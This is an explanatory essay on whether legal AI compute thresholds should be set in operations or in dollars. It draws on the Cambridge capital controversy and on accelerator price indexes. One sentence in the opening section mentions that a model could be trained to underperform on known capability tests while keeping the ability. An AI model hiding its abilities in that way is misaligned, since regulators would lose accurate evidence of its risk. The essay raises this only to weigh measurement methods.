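# Operations or money: how to measure AI compute for thresholds in law

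## What a compute threshold measures and how operations convert to money

A compute threshold is an amount of computing, set in law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or securing it against theft. The best-known thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25. Other laws use thresholds measured in money, based on either the cost of the computing or what the company earns in a year. A threshold in operations and one in dollars can cover the same models when a legislature adopts them and different models two years later,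 because the price of an operation changes.

### Operations, chips and training runs

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction with what came next, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this with the next piece. The whole procedure is called a training run. The largest runs usually last two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Union's Joint Research Centre.

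An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers call it a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", after the format in which computers usually store the numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations in the training run. For a language model, this is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, because passing one token (a word or part of a word) through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues allowed for the details that this estimate leaves out and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

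AI computation runs on accelerators, chips built to perform very many operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is rated at close to 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit numbers, which is a theoretical peak. In a real run, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. The share of the rated speed it achieves is its utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for language models.

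Operations can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, their utilisation and the duration of the run. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1. At an assumed 40% utilisation, these chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with the usual length of a training run. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

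### Why legislators count training operations

Legislators care about the amount of arithmetic only as a measurable sign of which models could do serious harm. They want to find those models, preferably before anyone releases them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest argument for using training compute as a sign of risk. The argument rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more operations make fewer prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to have broader abilities, and a more able model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails in a job that people rely on it for. Each of these connections is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as an initial filter to select models for a regulator to examine more closely.

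A developer can calculate the number of operations before training from the planned number of parameters and tokens, whereas testing abilities directly requires a model to test. Developers do this calculation anyway, since a large run ties up thousands of chips. A regulator who knows the figure early can require protection against theft during training. Test results also depend on the choice of test and the wording of the questions, and a company could train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability. A developer who instead cuts the number of operations, without changing its methods, gets a worse model.

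Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), make much the same case and add that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so someone other than the developer has records that could be used to reconstruct the count. This is possible but not common practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

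The remaining reason is expense. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, so a high enough threshold excludes universities and small companies. Unlike the other reasons, this one concerns the developer's budget rather than the model, and it depends on the price of computing. Pistillo and colleagues expect a fixed number of operations to cover more and more developers as computing gets cheaper, and suggest adding a cost test, like the $100 million test in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047.

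There are good objections to setting thresholds by training compute. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic progress in language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Work done after the main run matters too. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only "pre-training", the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. A year later Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training. They also reported that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened, in part because newer models also compute at length while answering. These findings make the 2024 recommendation look outdated. *Beyond Training* (2026) still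 regards training thresholds as a useful pre-screen, though one that leaves everything after training ungoverned.

Converting the threshold to dollars would keep every weakness that operations have as a sign of ability, because money spent on training buys operations. It would also add any weaknesses that come from using prices.

### Use, capacity and money

The operations in a training run are an amount used over a period, which economists call a flow. Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. The computing capacity installed in a data centre on a given date is a stock, measured in operations per second, and is closer to the combined top speed of all the cars in a garage. FLOP is the count and FLOP/s is the speed, but the two are easy to confuse, especially when the speed is written FLOPS. Heim and Koessler give a conversion for the A100, the H100's predecessor.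 At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

A limit on computing capacity restricts training by making large runs take too long. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations; 1,000 take almost eight years, and no developer would wait that long. A law can therefore rule out large runs in practice without counting operations. But the same chips also run finished models for customers, so a capacity limit restricts that use too. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters, and some proposals for international agreements limit both training operations and capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that give figures. They would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of them would also license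 or monitor hardware, with thresholds ranging from 16 H100s to 10^18 operations per second (about 1,000 H100s).

Money can likewise measure a flow (the cost of a run, a year's revenue) or a stock (the value of the chips a company owns). The cost of a run has a fixed arithmetical relation to the operations in it, but revenue does not. A company can spend heavily on training before it has any customers, and another can earn a lot from a model that was cheap to train.

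### From operations to dollars

The relation between operations and cost is this:

cost = operations ÷ (rated operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Performing 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million, assuming each chip is rated at 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% utilisation and costs $2 an hour. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 69.4 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 each.

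Only the last term in the formula, the price per chip-hour, comes from a market. The other terms are physical. The model and its data determine the number of operations, and the chip determines the rated speed. Engineers can measure utilisation, although it depends on their skill.

The physical terms can still change the cost a lot. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did a similar calculation, also with 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, and got $69.4 million. The two results differ only because Clark assumed 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Heim and Koessler probably also assumed 8-bit numbers to get $70 million at $1.80 an hour, since 16-bit numbers would require a utilisation of over 70%. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so two developers can have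 the same operation count even though one paid half as much as the other.

The price of a one-year rental contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table applies these prices to the same 10^26 operations.

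| Chip and number format | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2.00 | 69.4 million | $139 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 20% | $2.00 | 139 million | $278 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 60% | $2.00 | 46.3 million | $93 million |
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 40% | $2.00 | 34.7 million | $69 million |
| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 60% | $0.80 | 148 million | $119 million |
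| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $1.70 (contract, October 2025) | 69.4 million | $118 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | 69.4 million | $163 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 69.4 million | $190 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | 69.4 million | $245 million |

The last two rows describe the same run in the same month, but their prices differ by $55 million. A law that sets a limit in dollars has to specify whose price counts, or that difference will be open to legal dispute.

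It also has to specify which computing counts. All the figures above cover a single successful run and leave out staff and earlier experiments. Clark suggests multiplying by 1.5 for bugs and cluster failures, which raises $69 million to $104 million. Many large developers own their chips, so there is no rental bill. The hourly cost of an owned chip has to be worked out from its purchase price, the interest on the money tied up in it, its running costs and a guess at how many years it will stay useful.

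### Correcting for prices

Economists commonly use price indexes to separate changes in price from changes in quantity. A price index tracks the price of the same thing over time, usually with the starting date set at 100. Such indexes now exist for computing. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for the H100 and two other Nvidia chips, each a weighted mean of rental prices across the cloud market. When economists divide spending by a price index to estimate the quantity bought, they call the index a deflator.

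Suppose a company spends $100 million on training one year and $200 million the next, while the price of an operation halves. The price index falls from 100 to 50, or 0.5 times its first-year level. Dividing the second year's $200 million by 0.5 gives $400 million at the first year's prices, so the company has bought four times as many operations, although its nominal spending (the money it paid) has only doubled.

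The result depends on what counts as "the same thing". Clark assumed $0.80 an hour for an A100 and $2 for an H100, so a customer who switches from the A100 to the H100 pays 150% more per chip-hour. But at 16-bit precision the H100 has about 3.2 times the rated speed, so the price per rated operation falls by 22%. Allowing for such differences between products is called quality adjustment, and here it turns a price increase into a decrease.

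A threshold in dollars needs the same correction to keep matching a fixed amount of computing. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, it buys 1.44 × 10^26, so a model trained with twice as many operations can stay under the threshold. The threshold would have to fall to $50 million to match the original number of operations. Adjusting it for consumer inflation would normally raise it, which is the wrong direction. When rental prices rise, as they did in 2026, a fixed dollar threshold starts to cover smaller models.

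A threshold in operations fixes an amount of computation, but more developers can reach it as hardware gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $140 million run in the example would cost about $35 million after four years and under $10 million after eight or nine. They point out that cheaper hardware does not change the risk from a model above the threshold. But more developers can afford to cross it, which increases the burden on small companies and on the regulator. Raising the threshold would reduce that burden but would mean accepting more risk.

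The right unit for each law depends on what the legislator wanted the threshold to cover. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold stops covering models of a given size, while a fixed operations threshold starts to cover developers with smaller budgets. Neither works well for a legislator who wants to cover whichever models are the most advanced at the time, because the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, much faster than prices have fallen.

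## The Cambridge dispute over whether capital can be measured

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can calculate the number of operations in a training run without looking up a price. A building full of chips, cables and cooling equipment has no such count, so people usually reduce it to one number by adding up what everything in it is worth. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, economists argued about whether such a sum measures a quantity of anything. This became known as the Cambridge capital controversy, because most of the critics had ties to the University of Cambridge in England and the leading defenders worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

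### Robinson's question

Capital here means things made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and half-finished goods. In 1953–54 the English economist Joan Robinson published an article about how her colleagues measured it. They used a production function, a formula for the most output that given inputs can produce. Students learned to write it as Q = f(L, K), where Q is output, L is labour and K is capital. Labour was measured in hours of work. Robinson complained that teachers hurried students on before they could ask what unit K was measured in, and she called the production function "a powerful instrument of miseducation". *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) treats this complaint as the start of the public dispute.

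The difficulty is that capital goods are so unlike one another. A count of machines would treat a lathe and an oil refinery as equals, and a total weight would make concrete the most important kind of capital. Economists therefore add up money values. There are two ways to value a machine: by what it cost to make, or by what it will earn. Making it took time, so its cost includes a return on the money that the maker tied up along the way. Its earnings lie in the future, so a buyer discounts them, meaning that the buyer pays less today for a dollar that arrives later. Both calculations need an interest rate. (Robinson's side distinguished the rate of profit, which a business earns on its capital goods, from the rate of interest, which a lender charges. The simple examples treat them as equal.)

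This was a problem because economists wanted to use K to explain the rate of profit. Neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach, which explains prices by scarcity and individual choice, held that competition divides income between workers and owners according to marginal products. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. An hour of labour earns the marginal product of labour, and a unit of capital earns that of capital. The more capital an economy has, the less an extra unit adds and the lower the rate of profit. In this theory, the quantity of capital therefore determines the rate of profit, but nobody can state that quantity as a value without already knowing the rate of profit. Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist at Cambridge, asked in 1962 what use there was in a quantity of capital that "cannot be used for its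 traditional purpose" of determining the rate of interest.

The theory needed a unit of capital that did not depend on prices or on the division of income between wages and profits. Harcourt's chapter *Search for a Will-O'-The-Wisp* (1972) shows that this problem was older than Robinson's article. In 1905 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wrote to Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the day, about the doctrine that the marginal productivity of capital determines the rate of interest. He said that if capital is a sum of values, the doctrine is "never quite true and often not true at all". Wicksell thought it held for an individual but not for society's capital as a whole. The difference makes sense because a single firm can take prices and the interest rate as given when it decides whether to buy another machine, but a whole economy cannot.

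This kind of circularity isn't necessarily a mistake, because two unknowns can determine each other, as in a pair of simultaneous equations. The American economist Irving Fisher defended that view of interest as early as 1907. But the theory loses its one-way prediction that more capital brings a lower return. Some people also cared about the prediction for moral reasons. The American economist John Bates Clark had argued in 1891 that a social class receives, "under natural law, what it contributes" to output. If the contribution of capital depends on the rate of profit, it can't independently justify that rate.

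### What the interest rate does to the value of equipment

Suppose a set of equipment earns $100 million at the end of each year for five years and is then worthless. At an interest rate of 5%, the first payment is worth $100 million ÷ 1.05, or $95.2 million, today. The second is worth $100 million ÷ 1.05², or $90.7 million, and all five together are worth about $433 million. At 15%, the first payment is worth $87.0 million, the last is worth $49.7 million, and the total is $335 million. The equipment is worth 23% less at the higher rate, although it does the same work and earns the same money.

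A Wicksell effect is a change in the value of capital that accompanies a change in the interest rate. The example is a price Wicksell effect, because only the valuation of the equipment changes. In a real Wicksell effect, the equipment itself changes because businesses choose other machines or methods at a different interest rate. Statistics on the total value of capital combine the two effects.

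When the interest rate changes, the value of long-lived things changes by a larger percentage than the value of short-lived things, so a single correction cannot remove the price effect. Suppose the owner of the equipment also has a building that earns $40 million a year for 20 years.

| Asset | Value at 5% | Value at 15% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment: $100 million a year for 5 years | $433 million | $335 million | −23% |
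| Building: $40 million a year for 20 years | $498 million | $250 million | −50% |
| Total | $931 million | $586 million | −37% |

The building is the larger asset at 5% interest and the smaller one at 15%. This also limits what a price index can do. Suppose the owner buys a second, identical set of equipment. The capital stock grows by 46% when measured at the prices that go with 5% interest, and by 57% at the prices that go with 15%. Both figures describe the same purchase, and both are "real" in the statistician's sense because each holds prices constant. Robinson went further and held that a deflated value is still a sum of money and so cannot stand for a physical input, according to Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*. That seems too strong for a stock of identical machines, where dividing the total value by the price of one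 machine gives the number of machines. Her objection is harder to answer for a mixed stock, where the result depends on which prices the statistician holds constant.

### Two ways of making champagne

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, gave a small example in which a lower interest rate does not always lead to more capital-intensive production. A defender of the traditional theory could accept the earlier arguments and still expect that it always would, because businesses can afford methods that tie up more money for longer when borrowing is cheap. Paul Samuelson taught at MIT and was a leading defender of the neoclassical side.

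The example has two techniques for making a unit of champagne, using nothing but labour, time and free grapes. Technique A takes 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. The workers make brandy, which then ferments into champagne on its own. Technique B takes 2 units of labour three periods before, to make grape juice that ripens into wine, and another 6 units one period before, to shake the wine. The producer pays wages when the work happens and has to earn compound interest on them until the champagne is ready. With an interest rate of r per period and a wage of 1, the costs are:

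cost of A = 7(1 + r)²

cost of B = 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

Setting the two costs equal, dividing both sides by 1 + r and writing x for 1 + r gives 2x² − 7x + 6 = 0. The solutions are x = 1.5 and x = 2, so the two techniques cost the same at interest rates of 50% and 100%.

| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | A |
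| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

At zero interest, A is cheaper because it uses less labour. As the rate rises, interest at first adds more to the cost of A than to the cost of B, because all of A's labour waits for two periods while most of B's waits for only one. Above 50%, this outweighs B's extra unit of labour, and B becomes cheaper. But 2 of B's units wait for three periods, and compound interest grows fastest on the longest wait. Above 100%, the interest on those 2 units makes A cheaper again. Economists call this return to A reswitching. These rates look very high, but the example doesn't fix the length of a period. If a period lasts ten years, 50% and 100% correspond to about 4.1% and 7.2% a year.

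No physical ranking of the two techniques by capital intensity is consistent with the rule. If A is ranked as more capital-intensive, a fall in the rate from above 100% to below it moves producers to the less capital-intensive technique, which breaks the rule. If B is ranked as more capital-intensive, a fall from above 50% to below it does the same.

Ranking them by value doesn't help either. Suppose two producers each finish one unit of champagne every period, and the interest rate is 100%. The producer using A employs 7 workers and, just after paying them, owns a new batch worth 7 wages and a one-period-old batch worth 14. Its capital is worth 21 wages, or 3 per worker. The producer using B employs 8 workers and owns batches worth 2, 4 and 14 wages, for a total of 20, or 2.5 per worker. So when the rate drops just below 100% and B becomes the cheaper technique, capital per worker falls.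 Cohen and Harcourt use the term capital-reversing for cases like this, where the economy with the lower interest rate has less capital per worker.

The example also has a price Wicksell effect, whose direction depends on the unit used to value the goods. At zero interest, the producer using A has two batches of unfinished goods worth 14 wages, or 2 units of champagne. At 100% interest, the same two batches are worth 21 wages but only 0.75 units of champagne, because champagne has become much more expensive relative to labour. Their value has risen by half when measured in wages but fallen by more than half when measured in champagne.

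The example compares economies that have settled at different interest rates. It doesn't show what happens in one economy while its rate falls, when producers have wine in the cellar and plans based on the old rate. Robinson thought this distinction mattered more than reswitching, and in 1975 she published an article called "The Unimportance of Reswitching". She objected to economists who treated a series of such comparisons as a history of how capital accumulates.

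### How MIT came to concede

Robinson and David Champernowne, who commented on her article, both noticed reswitching in the 1950s, but it looked like a curiosity. It became central after Sraffa published *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* in 1960. Sraffa worked out prices from both the methods of production and the rate of profit. Industries differ in how much of their cost consists of labour done long ago, so a change in the rate of profit shifts relative prices, including those of the machines.

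Samuelson tried to defend the simple production function in 1962. His "surrogate production function" started from an economy with many kinds of machine and derived a formula that behaved as if there were a single substance called capital. The derivation required him to assume that every industry used labour and machines in the same proportions. Under that assumption, a change in the rate of profit raises or lowers all costs equally and relative prices do not change, so the problem never arises. Samuelson later realised that the model had in effect only one commodity.

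In 1965 David Levhari published a seemingly stronger defence, a proof that reswitching could not happen in a whole economy if every industry depended directly or indirectly on every other. Luigi Pasinetti, one of the Cambridge critics, constructed a counterexample, and Levhari and Samuelson (1966) retracted the proof in *The Nonswitching Theorem is False*. In his "summing up" in the same issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Samuelson conceded that the simple propositions about capital and interest "cannot be universally valid".

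This settled the logical question, and both sides accepted the result, but it had surprisingly little effect on what economists did. In the 1980s, new theories of growth and of business cycles brought back production functions with a single K, usually without mentioning the controversy. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, say that the English side won the argument but arguably failed to change how economists model capital. They think this happened largely because the critics had no usable replacement. A model with one kind of capital needs very little data, and in the 1960s economists had neither the data nor the computers for models with hundreds of kinds.

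### Can economists do without the exact unit?

Robert Solow, Samuelson's colleague at MIT, built the best-known growth model with a single K, and never claimed that it was exact. In 1966 he called the economy-wide production function "either an illuminating parable, or else a mere device for handling data". He was willing to use it as long as it gave good results and to drop it when something better came along. The historian of economics Mark Blaug mocked the critics' stricter standard by saying that if a car turned out to need five tyres instead of four, they would decide it was no longer a car and switch to an aeroplane. Sraffa had already rejected this kind of defence in 1961, arguing that a statistician can live with an approximate measure, but a theory that rests on a definition of capital needs the definition to be exact.

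Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. An approximate total is enough to show that one country has far more equipment than another. But if the total changes with the rate of profit, it can't support a claim that the quantity of capital determines profits.

Other neoclassical economists, such as Christopher Bliss and Frank Hahn, stopped using a total for capital. In general equilibrium theory, which solves for all prices and quantities at once, every type of machine is a separate input with its own price and marginal product. Nothing has to be added up, so Robinson's question does not arise. But the old prediction no longer follows. Bliss concluded in 1975 that general equilibrium theory does not support the idea that an input will be cheaper in an economy that has more of it. The Italian economist Fabio Petri complained that many economists overlooked this loss.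 They defended the one-capital model by citing general equilibrium theory, although economists had moved to that theory mainly because of the trouble with treating capital as one input.

A third reply is that reswitching hardly ever happens. In *An empirical investigation of paradoxes*, Han and Schefold (2006) looked for it in 32 input–output tables from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each table lists how much each industry buys from every other, which gives a rough picture of a country's methods of production. They treated the tables as sets of alternative methods and worked out which combinations would be most profitable at each rate of profit. They found one case of reswitching. Related anomalies, in which capital or labour moved in the "wrong" direction, appeared in about 3.65% of the cases they tested.

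This is fairly good evidence against treating champagne-style examples as normal, though input–output tables record purchases in money, and Petri has questioned whether they can be used to answer a question about physical methods. But the low rate of reswitching doesn't help with valuation. Schefold (2020), in *What remains of the Cambridge critique of capital theory*, accepts that reswitching is rare and offers a theoretical explanation, but finds Wicksell effects everywhere, both the kind traditional theory expected and the opposite kind. These effects matter much more than reswitching to anyone who wants to measure a stock of equipment in dollars.

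### Adding up different machines without prices

Franklin Fisher, also at MIT, thought both sides were wrong to treat the problem as specific to capital. Totals for labour and output need justification too, since an hour of a surgeon's work and an hour of a cleaner's are no more alike than a lathe and a truck. Fisher asked under what technical conditions a total would behave like a single input. His answer for capital, published in 1965, was that all firms must have the same production function except for a number measuring how efficient their capital is. One firm's machine must be equivalent to, say, 1.7 of another firm's machines in every use and with any amount of labour.

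Solow had given a related condition in his first reply to Robinson. Two kinds of capital can count as one if the rate at which one replaces the other doesn't depend on the number of workers. Brick and wooden buildings probably meet this condition, but bulldozers and trucks probably don't. One-ton and two-ton trucks probably don't either, because the number of drivers affects how many small trucks can replace a large one. Solow expected real equipment to seldom meet the condition, even approximately.

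Baqaee and Farhi reach the same conclusion in a much more general model, with any number of industries that buy from each other. Outside special cases, no group of different inputs behaves exactly like a single one. But they show why price-weighted totals often work tolerably well. For a small change, weighting each input by its share of revenue gives the right effect on output. Errors arise when the change is large enough to alter how easily the inputs can replace one another. They propose keeping as many separate inputs as the technology requires and calculating how the whole economy behaves from its parts.

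### Do the statistics test anything?

Production functions fit the data well, which would be odd if the total for capital had no meaning. In 1928 Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted one to American figures, in the form Q = A × L^a × K^(1−a), where A is the level of technology. The exponents give the percentage by which output rises when labour or capital rises by 1%. Cobb and Douglas found 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, close to the shares of income that went to wages and profits. This looked like good evidence that labour and capital are each paid what they add to output.

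Felipe and McCombie, who have worked on the question for more than 30 years, argue that the fit comes from bookkeeping. The statistics record output as a sum of money, V, and every dollar of it goes either to workers or to owners. If w is the average wage, J the money value of capital and r the rate of profit on it, then

V = wL + rJ

by definition, whatever the technology. Suppose wages take 75% of income, and in one year employment grows by 1%, the wage by 2% and the value of capital by 4%, while the rate of profit stays the same. Output must then grow by 0.75 × (1% + 2%) + 0.25 × 4% = 3.25%. An economist who assumes a production function would attribute 0.75 points of this growth to extra labour, 1 point to extra capital and the remaining 1.5 points to better technology. But those 1.5 points are simply the wage increase multiplied by the wage share.

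If the income shares stay constant over time, the same identity can take the form

V = B × w^a × r^(1−a) × L^a × J^(1−a)

where a is the wage share and B is a constant. This looks like the formula of Cobb and Douglas, with wages and the rate of profit in the place of technology. A statistician who fits that formula to money data will find exponents equal to the income shares if the technology term follows wages and profits closely enough. The result would be the same if no production function existed.

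Anwar Shaikh illustrated the point in 1974 with invented data points that spelled the word HUMBUG on a graph. He gave them the profit shares that Solow had used in a famous study of American growth, then applied Solow's procedure. The data fitted a Cobb–Douglas function extremely well. Solow objected that Shaikh's calculation had already used the income shares. When Solow fitted the function directly, assuming that technology improved along a straight line, it explained about 0.5% of the variation in the HUMBUG data. The function usually fits real data far better, so Solow concluded that the good fit must reflect something real. In 1980 Shaikh answered that the straight line had caused the poor fit, and that replacing it with a wavy curve restored the good one. But the curve had more than a dozen adjustable numbers, and a curve that flexible can fit almost anything. Solow was right that the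 identity alone doesn't guarantee a good fit for a simple formula. Income shares must also be fairly steady, and wages and profits must follow a smooth path.

But steady shares could have other causes, such as firms setting prices by adding a fixed percentage to labour costs. In 1971 Fisher simulated economies in which no economy-wide production function could exist, and the Cobb–Douglas formula still fitted well as long as the wage share was roughly constant. This makes it hard to treat a good fit as evidence for the theory. It doesn't show that the theory is false, because competitive firms with a true Cobb–Douglas technology would produce the same figures. In a later paper, Fisher, Solow and James Kearl judged these functions too useful to give up and recommended handling them "gingerly".

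Solow also objected in 1987 that, if the critique were right, it would apply equally to physical data from a single factory, and surely such data can teach us something about technology. Felipe and McCombie reply that physical quantities obey no such identity, since tonnes of steel don't have to equal hours of work plus furnaces. In simulations with Aashish Mehta, they found that estimates from physical data recovered the true technical relationship, while estimates from money data recovered the income shares. Converting physical quantities to money can therefore remove the technical information the researcher was looking for.

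### From capital to computing

The Cambridge economists were arguing about profits in whole economies, so applying their results to AI compute is an inference, and some of the argument doesn't apply. The circularity that troubled Robinson and Sraffa doesn't matter for a compute law, because legislators aren't trying to explain the rate of interest from the stock of chips. Reswitching also matters little, because it seems to be rare. The valuation problem and the problem of adding up different machines still apply.

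Neither directly affects a count of operations in a single run. The count for Llama 3.1 is the same at 5% interest as at 15%. Operations differ in precision, much as hours of work differ in skill, but a regulator can handle that with a counting rule, without using market prices.

A threshold on the value of installed equipment would be much more exposed to changes in interest rates. If a law covered every company whose computing equipment was worth more than $400 million, the owner of the five-year equipment in the earlier example would be covered at 5% interest but not above about 8%, even with every machine still running. Using the purchase price instead would avoid the effect of later rate changes, but two companies with identical equipment could then fall on different sides of the threshold because one bought it a year later at a lower price. Anyone estimating the AI capital stock in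 dollars must also choose between current value and purchase price.

The cost of a training run is a flow, but the valuation problem can return if the developer owns its chips, because the cost then depends on an interest rate that is partly the developer's choice. If a chip costs $30,000, runs all the time and is worthless after five years, the owner has to charge about $6,930 a year, or $0.79 an hour, to recover the price with 5% interest. At 15%, the charge is $8,950 a year, or $1.02 an hour. The run of 10^26 operations on H100s, which takes 69.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, would then cost $55 million at 5% interest or $71 million at 15%, before electricity and other running costs.

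Physical totals don't depend on interest rates, but they must still meet Fisher's condition. Converting chips to H100-equivalents by their rated speed is exact only if one chip can replace another at the same ratio in every job. This may be close to true for chips of similar design. A 2009 study of American firms by Daniel Wilson, described by Felipe and McCombie, found that high-tech equipment tended to substitute for other high-tech equipment and to complement low-tech equipment. If AI data centres are similar, a total for chips alone makes more sense than one that also includes buildings and generators.

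Even among chips, the ratio can depend on the job. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed of an H100 and the same memory speed counts as two H100s when arithmetic is the bottleneck, but as one when memory speed is. Any single rating, including those used in export controls, therefore favours some jobs over others.

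## What happened to accelerator prices, 2013 to 2026

A sum of money can stand for a quantity of computing only if the price is known. The two kinds of evidence on AI chip prices seem at first to conflict. Launch prices, adjusted for performance, fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. But rents for chips already on the market rose steeply in 2026, and the rent of one leading chip almost quadrupled in under nine months.

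### How a hedonic index works

New accelerators differ so much from old ones that a statistician can't simply follow the price of one model. A hedonic price index treats each chip as a bundle of characteristics and estimates, from many chips at once, how much each characteristic adds to the price. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, built such an index at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They took launch prices mainly from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI and fitted this equation:

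log(price) = constant + year effect + a × log(operations per second) + b × log(memory) + c × log(power draw)

In their preferred version, a is 0.29, b is 1.55 and c is −0.60. Because the equation uses logarithms, each number is the percentage change in price that goes with a 1% increase in the corresponding characteristic. Doubling a chip's speed raises its expected price by 22%, since 2^0.29 is 1.22. Doubling its memory almost triples it. A chip that draws more power for the same speed and memory sells for less, presumably because it costs more to run, though the estimate of c is only weakly significant.

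The year effect is the part of the price that the characteristics don't explain. It measures how much more or less a chip cost than one with the same characteristics launched in 2019. Suppose a 2019 chip cost $10,000, and a 2024 chip with three times the speed, twice the memory and the same power draw costs $14,000. At 2019 prices, the newer chip would have cost about $40,000 (1.38 × 2.93 × $10,000), so its price is 35% of what it would have been in 2019. If all chips followed this pattern, the index for 2024 would be 0.35.

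The published index is close to this. It fell from 10.7 in 2013 to 1 in 2019 and 0.34 in 2024, an average of 27% a year. The decline slowed from about 33% a year before 2019 to about 19% a year afterwards. On a comparable measure, prices of information and communication equipment fell by about 12.5% a year during the boom of 1990–2001.

### How firm is the 27%?

The database lists more than 170 accelerators, but Luduvice and Pinheiro found prices for only 56 launched since 2013, and 53 of these had data on all the characteristics. That is four or five chips for each launch year. Based on the standard errors in their main regression, the 2013 price level could plausibly be 6 to 40 times that of 2019. The range for 2024 is narrower, at about 0.18 to 0.66 times the 2019 level. When they dropped the most overpriced tenth of the chips and reran the regression, the 2013 estimate fell from about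 15 to 10.7 times the 2019 level, but the 2024 estimate barely changed.

They also set a year effect to zero if it was not statistically significant. Effects are measured relative to 2019, and those for 2020 and 2022 are not significant in the main regression, so this rule would put both years at exactly the 2019 level. But an imprecise estimate isn't evidence that prices stayed the same. The effects for 2013 and 2024 are significant, so the rule changes only the path between those years, not the total fall.

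Another weakness is that the index uses launch prices, which may differ from what buyers pay. A company that orders 50,000 chips may negotiate a discount, and a buyer in a shortage may pay a premium. Chips that a company designs for its own data centres may have no price. The index also leaves out price changes after launch.

The choice of characteristics matters more than any of this. Luduvice and Pinheiro report three versions of the regression, whose year effects imply the following price levels.

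| Characteristics included | 2013 (2019 = 1) | 2024 (2019 = 1) | Average fall per year, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 11.9 | 1.03 | 20% |
| Operations per second, memory | 8.8 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Operations per second, memory, power draw | 15.3 | 0.34 | 29% |
| The same three, without the most overpriced tenth (published index) | 10.7 | 0.34 | 27% |

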